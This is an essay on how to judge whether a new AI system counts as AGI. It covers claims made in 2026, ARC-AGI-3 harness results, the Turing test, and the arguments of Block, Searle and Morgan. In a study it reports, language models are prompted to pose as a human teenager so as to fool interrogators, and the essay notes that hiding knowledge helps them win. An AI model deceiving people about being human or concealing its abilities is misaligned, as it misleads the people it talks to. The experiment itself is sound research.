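# How to judge whether a new AI system is intelligent when no test is decisive

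## What is in dispute when people ask whether a machine is intelligent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can do many kinds of task and do each kind well. Researchers dispute its exact definition and have no test whose result all of them would accept. This mattered less when the term appeared only in technical papers. In September 2026 the president of a leading AI company and the chief executive of the firm that supplies its chips both said that AGI had arrived. Other researchers disagreed, and nobody could point to a measurement that would settle the question.

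### The claims and denials of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, suggested that Astra might mark the arrival of AGI and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He offered this as a personal view. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that he left readers to decide for themselves, then added, "I think we're there." He said he had once expected a single big moment, but AGI had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The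 New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The launch materials made no formal claim, as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He congratulated OpenAI and pointed out that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had invested $30bn in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim (Fortune, 2026). Huang plainly did, which is a reason to ask him for evidence, but the incentive does not make his claim false, as The Next Web also conceded.

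The denials had different grounds. Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and said that Astra did not meet conventional definitions anyway, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in the same article that the public evidence could not support the claim, because nobody has a stable enough definition to judge it against. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test of unfamiliar game-like puzzles produced Astra's most quoted result, said it was not claiming AGI either.

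Neither executive attached a definition, a test or a threshold to his statement, as the AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). This is clear for Huang, but reports about Brockman differ. The Next Web credits him with using OpenAI's phrase "systems generally smarter than humans", while Constantin, writing for the same outlet four days earlier, attributes it only to the company. Brockman offered no threshold in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI an "almost blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's line. Even if he did have OpenAI's phrase in mind, it sets no threshold, because it leaves open Johnson's questions about which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools.

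The omission is odder because both men had offered working definitions earlier in the year, as R&D World reported. Brockman's was a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer. Huang's was far more modest, requiring only an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He conceded that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. In September, Brockman emphasized Astra's skill at operating computers, which recalls his earlier definition, but he did not say that Astra met it.

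### Three questions in one sentence

The claim that "AGI has arrived" combines the questions of what "AGI" means, what a system can do, and how people should treat a system that can do those things. Two people can agree on any one of these and still disagree about the others.

Walsh mostly doubts Astra's ability. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Anyone with access to the model could test this by giving both the same tasks. Johnson doubts that "AGI" has a stable definition, and no experiment on Astra would settle that. But if there is no stable definition to judge Astra against, "it is not AGI" is as hard to defend as "it is", and the natural response is to give neither answer.

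How people treat a system is also a separate matter. AGI used to be a trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, so deciding whether a system qualified had contractual consequences. Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer a trigger. That change to the contract reduced the consequences of calling Astra AGI without changing Astra itself.

On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. According to The Next Web's summary, he argued that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. One can accept or reject that argument without deciding whether Astra is AGI. Some questions about how to treat a system depend on its specific abilities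 and the safeguards in place, and knowing whether it counts as AGI does little to help answer them.

### Intelligence, capacity and verdict

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a hiker who loses her map and works out the way home from the sun and the slope of the ground shows intelligence. The definition is usable but less neutral than it looks, because somebody has to choose which goals and environments count. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list it among proposals that leave such value judgements unexamined. They compare intelligence with health, a concept that also depends on judgements about which conditions are desirable, and note that psychologists have studied human intelligence for generations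 without agreeing on what it is.

A capacity is a narrower thing, a stable ability of a system that explains its behaviour on many tasks. The capacity to plan, for example, helps to explain why a person can pack for a long trip, schedule building work and see a chess ending through. General intelligence is competence that is both broad and deep, such as that of a doctor who also keeps sound accounts, argues well about politics and picks up a new language when she moves abroad. A pocket calculator lacks general intelligence because it can do only arithmetic, although at a superhuman level. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) had the opposite profile, with broad but weak abilities. Musser uses both examples in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* to separate generality from level of skill.

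A verdict is a stated answer to whether a system has a capacity. It may be provisional, and it may apply to only one purpose. For example, someone can give the verdict "This model plans well enough to book staff travel unsupervised" without taking a view on whether the model could plan a hospital's evacuation.

A judgment about a system's intelligence can be wrong in two ways. False attribution means crediting a system with a capacity it lacks, as when a patient takes a chatbot's fluent sympathy for an understanding of his case. Marcus thinks this error is widespread and ties it to the Eliza effect, the tendency of users to treat programs as if they had human-like capabilities. False denial means concluding that a system lacks a capacity it has, as when an examiner decides that a model cannot plan because it did poorly with software that erased its notes after every move. This is a practical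 worry, since ARC Prize scored Astra at 62.7% with a standard harness (the software that feeds a model its task and keeps its memory) and at 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves.

Intelligence concerns what a system can do, so it is a separate question from consciousness, which is whether the system has any experience at all. A machine's ability to prove theorems does not by itself show that it feels anything. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's article that some people who now say "AGI" have consciousness or even a soul in mind.

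### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard reads this as requiring both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing each step. The definition is attractive because employers already have ways of judging whether someone has done a job. But Johnson objects that what counts as "economically valuable" depends partly on labour markets, wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward. A change in wages or licensing law could therefore make a system AGI, or stop it being AGI, without any change to the system itself.

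A cognitive definition compares the machine with a human mind and leaves out its effect on the labour market. Walsh relied on one when he spoke of matching all human cognitive capabilities. A 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors gives a more exact version, which requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus helped to develop that version, but he used a different standard when he argued against Huang. This was a list of ten demanding tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and the two agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consultancy, objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI.

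The skill-acquisition definition judges a system by how it learns. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skills it did not already have, so a long list of skills proves little if each one took enormous training. Joscha Bach, one of the early researchers to take up the term AGI, argues similarly in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet, and would learn better than people do from much less reading. People who accept this approach can still disagree about what counts as learning. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery wondered whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that it makes no difference whether a system's memory is in its internal weights or in notes it writes to itself, as long as it adapts to what its user needs.

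A system can meet one of these definitions and fail the others, as two invented examples show. The first, Clerk, was trained on millions of recorded working days and outperforms people at most paid work without supervision. But it cannot follow a simple story if the teller leaves out the obvious parts, and it needs months of new recordings whenever an office changes its procedures. Clerk meets only the economic definition. The second, Novice, works out any unfamiliar game or device in as few attempts as a person needs, but it knows almost nothing and nobody would employ it. It meets the skill-acquisition definition but falls far short of an educated adult and of most workers. The makers of either system could truthfully announce AGI, although they would be selling very different products.

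Some people set the bar lower than any of these definitions. Agüera y Arcas holds that breadth alone is enough and that AGI therefore came with the first large language models. He argues that predicting the next word well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language gains an open-ended range of other abilities. An obvious objection is that language and reasoning are separable in humans, since people who lose their speech to brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics. He answers that language models have no such clean division between the two. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of AGI research, remains unpersuaded after using Astra. He finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

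Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar term gives the impression of a shared goal where none exists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an irrelevant marketing term, according to Information Age. OpenAI's president nevertheless welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

### Deep uncertainty

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study of long-term policy by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes for the RAND Corporation, describes a kind of uncertainty that fits this dispute well. They call uncertainty deep when the people facing a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities to use in it, or the value of the possible outcomes. Roulette is uncertain but not deeply so, because everyone at the table agrees on how the wheel works, what the odds are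 and what currency the winnings are paid in.

The participants in the September dispute disagree about all three. Agüera y Arcas and Walsh have different views of how abilities are related. If mastering language leads to every other ability, strong results in a few areas are good evidence about the rest. Walsh treats the ARC puzzles as a measure of one part of intelligence among many, and on that view a near-perfect score is weak evidence about the other parts.

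Walsh was all but certain that a search would turn up childishly simple failures, whereas Brockman thought it reasonable to say that the AGI era had begun. Neither gave a probability. Brockman had said in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there", but he was estimating how far along the field was, not how likely he was to be right.

Johnson disagrees with the charter about what to value. She asks why economic productivity should mark the threshold of general intelligence when care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning do not. Someone who shares her priorities could see a machine take over most paid work and still deny that it had general intelligence.

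Agreeing on a definition would be of limited help. Even if everyone adopted the charter's wording, Johnson could still object to the priorities built into it, and Agüera y Arcas and Walsh would still draw different conclusions from the same score. Walsh and Brockman might bring their expectations closer together if they could find a test whose result both would accept.

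## Why has no test been accepted as decisive?

Police trust a breathalyser because a laboratory can check its readings against blood samples. A decisive test of intelligence would need the same kind of trust. All intelligent systems and no others would have to pass it, and people on both sides would have to agree on this before seeing any results. If Walsh and Brockman had accepted such a test in August, they could have settled their disagreement in September by giving it to Astra.

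No test has been accepted as decisive because there is no agreed way to check one. To find out whether a test passes unintelligent systems, one must already know which systems are unintelligent, and people disagree about that. Both sides accept that humans are intelligent. ARC Prize, in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), calls them "our only proof point of general intelligence". But a test that works on people may not work on machines. For example, finishing a page of long multiplication takes some concentration for a child but none for a calculator.

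Tests can overestimate or underestimate intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues. A test taker can also do badly only because the procedure is unfamiliar or the material is hard to see.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a party game for three. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a human from a machine.

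Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that if the meaning of "think" depends on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll would have to answer the question, which is absurd. The game at least has an outcome that people can count. It also leaves the machine's body out of the judgment, and its typed questions can cover almost any subject.

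In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The player declines to write the sonnet, then takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and gives an answer that is off by 100. Turing may have made the error by accident or as a joke, but it helps the player seem human, because a player who added large numbers instantly and perfectly would look like a machine.

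Turing claimed less for the imitation game than people often suppose. He treated a win as significant but left open what a loss would mean. He admitted that a machine might lose because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play well.

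Turing did not set a pass mark for his test. His main wording compares the machine with the man in the original imitation game, but doesn't give the man's success rate. Later in the paper he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine could meet that prediction by fooling 30% of interrogators. Modern experimenters often require 50%, the rate expected if interrogators were guessing.

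### What happened when a language model passed

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, then replicated the study with 158 workers recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the human. The two studies included 1,023 games in total.

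Jones and Bergen tested three language models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, together with ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In the basic prompt, they told each language model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it some background such as recent news. For some games they also told the model to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who usually answers in fewer than five words, leaves out full stops and apostrophes, and does not know much about the world. They chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

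The table gives each system's win rate, which is the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

| System | Persona | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

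With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real humans it was up against in both groups. LLaMa with the persona roughly matched the humans in the undergraduate group and beat them in the Prolific group. The interrogators were attentive enough to spot ELIZA most of the time, so a win rate near 50% doesn't mean that they weren't paying attention.

Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa passed reliably. Both did significantly worse than chance with the undergraduates, though not on Prolific. The result also depends on the pass mark. By Turing's 30% figure, GPT-4.5 without the persona would have passed on Prolific and narrowly failed with the undergraduates.

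Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that "No single test of intelligence could be decisive". Their records show why a sceptic could accept all their figures and still doubt that the models are intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often justified their verdicts by how a witness wrote. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were among the most accurate, so a model that knows a great deal does better if it hides this.

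Jones and Bergen dispute the idea that the models won by superficial tricks. They argue that every game pits the machine against a real person, so it has to appear more human than that person, which such tricks alone cannot achieve. But if interrogators judge by style, a machine with the right style can beat a person who happens to write stiffly. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without any change to the underlying model. Jones and Bergen are more convincing when they say that it makes little difference whether the credit goes to the model or to the people who wrote its prompt, since developers could train the same behaviour into the model. But that concerns who deserves credit for a humanlike performance, and the sceptic doubts that such a performance shows intelligence.

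A sceptic can also ask for a harder test, with an hour of questioning, expert interrogators and a cash prize for catching the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest such variations themselves. Passing that test would be much more impressive than passing one with five minutes of chat. But two well-known arguments are meant to show that even a perfect record would not be enough to establish that a machine is intelligent.

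### A machine with a stored answer for everything

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised one of these arguments in 1956, in their preface to the collection *Automata Studies*. They observed that a machine could in principle satisfy Turing's criterion by looking up every response in a kind of dictionary, and that this is not what people ordinarily mean by thinking. The philosopher Ned Block developed the idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further remark, it finds a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and again types the next line, until time runs out.

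The argument goes like this:

1. Such a machine is possible in principle, because only finitely many typed conversations fit into a fixed time.
2. It would pass the test, because each of its replies is one that a sensible person might have given.
3. It is not intelligent, because all it does is look things up. The programmers did the thinking when they wrote the conversations.
4. So a machine can pass the test without being intelligent.

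The most common reply is that nobody could build the machine, and a rough calculation supports this. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which gives roughly 2^300, or 10^90, different sensible messages of that length. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, too few to store a reply to every possible opening message even at one atom per reply. An hour's conversation would require far more entries because it contains many messages.

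Block knew that the lookup table would be absurdly large, but he was arguing about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be conceivable. He seems to be right that if two machines could behave identically while one merely looked up its answers, intelligence must depend partly on how a machine produces its behaviour. But someone testing an actual machine wants to know whether that machine might be a lookup table, and physics rules that out. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued similarly in 2007 that a machine of realistic size that keeps giving sensible answers must have some compact way of producing them.

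That reply rules out the giant table but not less extreme possibilities, such as a machine that combines some reasoning with a large stock of remembered patterns. Such a machine could manage with fewer patterns if interrogators were predictable, and most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators were quite predictable, since they asked people about their day. Success in such a game is therefore weak evidence of how much reasoning produced the answers, though harder and stranger questions would make it stronger.

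### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), does not depend on a table of answers. He imagines himself locked in a room with a large rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. The rulebook tells him which symbols to write in response, identifying them only by their shapes. His answers are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is in the room. Searle is doing by hand what a computer does when it runs a program. Step by step, his argument is:

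1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program when he follows the rulebook.
3. Searle does not understand any Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The best reply, known as the systems reply, challenges the first step. Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program, as a processor is one part of a computer. Any understanding would belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese, so Searle's failure to understand it is little evidence about whether the room does.

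Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. But this assumes that he would notice any understanding in his head. Suppose someone asks him in Chinese where he grew up. The rules might produce an answer about a childhood in Shanghai, while Searle, who grew up in Denver, has no idea what he has just written. His head may now support two sets of abilities, only one of which he can report on. The systems reply shows that Searle cannot prove the room lacks understanding by consulting his own experience, though it does not prove that the room understands Chinese.

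Searle's argument counts against a machine's intelligence only if intelligence requires understanding in his sense. He grants that the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, as Legg and Hutter define it, he has given no reason to deny it to a system that does so. But people who think intelligence requires understanding, and who find his argument convincing, have a reason to reject every test of behaviour, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Searle could follow a rulebook for chess, mathematics or a video game just as blindly as he follows the one for Chinese.

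### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed the ARC tests so that memorized answers would help as little as possible. Ordinary benchmarks often resemble the material that models train on, so a model can score well from memory. Each ARC task is therefore supposed to be new to the system that takes it.

Even this did not hold up for long. In its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes that recent models learned its two earlier tests from huge numbers of similar tasks, whether or not the developers intended it. Both tests use grids in which each number stands for a colour, and Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. A model trained on millions of practice tasks is very different from Block's machine, but it raises a similar doubt about where the answers come from.

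ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 simple games, and ARC Prize keeps 110 of them private. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge is little help.

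ARC Prize scores players by how few actions they need. For each level, it divides the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the AI took, then squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize gives later levels more weight and caps the credit for beating the human. It treats efficiency as central because a system that needs few actions has learned the rules quickly rather than just trying everything.

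*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best AI systems scored 0.26% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026. In April, ARC Prize adopted a more typical human player as its baseline, and that month's revision of the technical paper gives the best score at release as 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

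The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses conversations that would otherwise be too long. Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

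ARC Prize originally planned to use no harness for official scores because it did not want to measure the ingenuity of people who build harnesses. It had found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University, but scored 0% both ways on another game. The researchers had developed their harness on a few of the public games, and what they put into it helped with some games but not others.

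But the software that connects a model to a game has to decide what the model remembers between moves, and that decision can lower its score. OpenAI made this complaint in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. ARC Prize defended its standardized approach as the fair way to compare models, according to The Decoder, but it now publishes results from both setups.

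The 99.9% seems the better guide to what Astra can do, because preserving its reasoning and compressing the conversation give it no hints about the games, and human players also keep their train of thought between moves. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. Many reports wrongly compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The Next Web made the same mistake before pointing it out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

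ARC Prize accepts that Astra reached human parity by its measure of efficiency. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. While *ARC-AGI-3* was still in development, ARC Prize had written on the test's preview page that people could declare AGI once a machine learned as efficiently as humans do. It nevertheless declined to declare AGI in September, saying it had made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. These positions are compatible because the games are a small sample of what people can learn, and ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. An outsider also can't tell from the score alone how much practice a model has had on similar games.

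By 20 November, five more models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had joined Astra in scoring above 96% in ARC Prize's *Results*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100%. ARC Prize does not name the harness in that list, but Astra's score of 99.95% fits the Provider Adapter result. If a near-perfect score were proof of AGI, three companies would have built it by that date.

ARC Prize has been more willing to draw conclusions from failure. It wrote on the preview page that as long as there is a gap between human and machine learning, "we do not have AGI." Turing did the opposite, giving weight to a win and little to a loss. A low score is hard to interpret because it can have several causes. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly partly because the software kept erasing its memory. A system that solved every level but took four times as many actions as the human would score only about 6%.

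Not all humans do well either. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. All ten players completed one of the public games, but only two of fourteen completed another. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Requiring a high score for general intelligence would therefore exclude many of the people ARC Prize tested.

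### The tests that Astra has not taken

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a body for AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests. It stated at the outset that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The list includes the imitation game, psychometric tests like those psychologists give people, a test in which a machine must do ordinary paid jobs, and the ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage proposed.

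Astra has not taken all of the tests. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. The society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Results from earlier models are weak evidence about a new one. GPT-4.5 fooled most of its interrogators, while GPT-4o, from the same company, fooled about a fifth, so one model's result does not carry over to the next. The AGI Society makes a similar point about mathematics. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize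 and check it, so the result does not show what Astra can do alone.

The results available for Astra itself vary a good deal. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results can support either side of the argument over whether Astra is AGI, depending on whether someone cites the mathematics or AutomationBench. The AGI Society's list helps show what is missing, but it has no rule for how many of the tests a system must pass or which matter most.

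Running the missing tests would not remove the problem. The coffee test, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* says is often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. Astra would need a robot body to attempt it, and if the robot dropped the cup, observers could reasonably blame the robot's hand rather than Astra's intelligence. A person who cannot use her arms would also fail the test, and nobody would doubt her intelligence because of it.

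## What do success and failure on a task show about an underlying capacity?

Linguists and psychologists would call the robot's dropped cup a failure of performance, which need not mean a lack of competence.

### Performance and competence

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. People who know English well still abandon sentences halfway and misspeak when tired, so a linguist who treated every slip as evidence of what speakers know would get English grammar wrong.

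The distinction applies to other capacities too. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate it with two students, one who cheats on a test and gets a good mark without knowing the subject, and one who knows the subject but fails because she is too anxious to think. An examiner who sees only the marks will wrongly conclude that the first student knows the subject and the second doesn't.

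Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without assuming that machines "know" things. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. It is hard to decide which conditions are ideal. A quiet room would help the anxious student, and so would a friend whispering the answers, but the whispered answers would let her succeed without knowing the material. Anyone excusing a failure therefore has to say what the capacity consists of and show that overcoming the obstacle is not part of it.

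Psychologists who study people apply the distinction to both successes and failures. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models almost always apply it only to successes, explaining them away while taking failures at face value. Caution about successes is reasonable because fluent and apt language came only from people until recently, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that it now makes users sense a mind behind the text, much as they see faces in clouds. Users should therefore distrust the impression left by a pleasant chat, but this does not make a failed test more reliable than a passed one.

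### Two ways to underrate a machine

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the common mistake of assuming that a system which fails a test of some capacity must lack it, when something else may have caused the failure. They take an example from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who studied whether language models follow the rules of grammar. A researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The models often did better by the second method. They could track verb agreement without being good at answering questions about it, like a small child who speaks correctly but can't explain why.

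Other cases are harder to judge. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "if ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores dropped, and concluded that the models had no general capacity for analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet. One can test this reply by giving the models a way to count, since their scores should recover if counting was the obstacle.

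People can also misjudge success on a task. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for refusing to credit a system with a capacity because it works differently from a person. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating roughly how large the sum is, working out the last digit separately, and combining the two to get 95. Children learn to add column by column and carry the one. A mechanistic chauvinist would say that Claude is therefore not really adding, even if its method worked for every pair of numbers.

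Millière and Rathkopf accept that mechanism matters. They agree that a system relying on a giant table of memorized sums would be incompetent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table. The problem with the table is its lack of generality, and a method can be general without being human. Researchers have sometimes mistaken the human way of doing something for the only way. For example, earlier work had suggested that feedback mechanisms were necessary for certain visual reasoning tasks. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that these mechanisms might not be necessary.

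The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to experiments in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He recommended giving machines the limitations that people have, giving people the limitations that machines have, or adapting the task to suit each. For example, image classifiers confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had people choose between labels in the same way, the people tended to pick the machine's answer. The machine's errors may therefore partly reflect the forced choice rather than a different way of seeing.

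Unequal conditions can also favour people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that humans beat language models on sentences where a verb has to agree with a noun several clauses away. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the human subjects had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

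### Morgan's canon

Animal psychologists have a much older rule, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who credits an animal with a capacity. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that one should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan knew that the dog had first lifted the latch by chance while looking out through the railings, and had then taken weeks to learn to do it without fumbling, so trial and error was enough to explain the trick. A visitor who didn't know this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

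*An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) applies similar reasoning to language models. It argues that because people built these models, they know that a basic stimulus-response mechanism is enough to produce the language. It concludes that showing the models have any cognitive processes at all would take extraordinary evidence. People who argue that language models only approximate intelligence statistically often start from the same premise.

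Fluency alone proves little, since a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing would be fluent whether or not it reasoned. But engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing what the training produced. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the mistake of treating a training objective as a complete account of what the finished system does. A model that memorized its sums and a model that learned to add would both be predicting the next word, so "it predicts the next word" cannot be the simpler alternative to "it adds".

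Morgan's canon also requires a ranking of faculties from low to high, and it is unclear how to rank them for machines. For a person, memorizing a billion sums is much harder than learning to add. A computer can easily store a billion sums, but for a network with limited storage, learning the rule may take less space than memorizing the sums. In a later edition, Morgan allowed explanations that appeal to a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

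Morgan's canon fails as a rule for judging machines because it guards only against crediting them with capacities they lack. Someone who follows it strictly will deny a capacity whenever a simpler explanation is available, however well the machine does. The canon works better as a rule for designing experiments. A researcher who suspects a simpler explanation should test a case where it predicts a different result. Morgan could have moved the latch to see whether his dog could still open the gate. The psychologist who exposed Clever Hans made sure that nobody the horse could see knew the answer.

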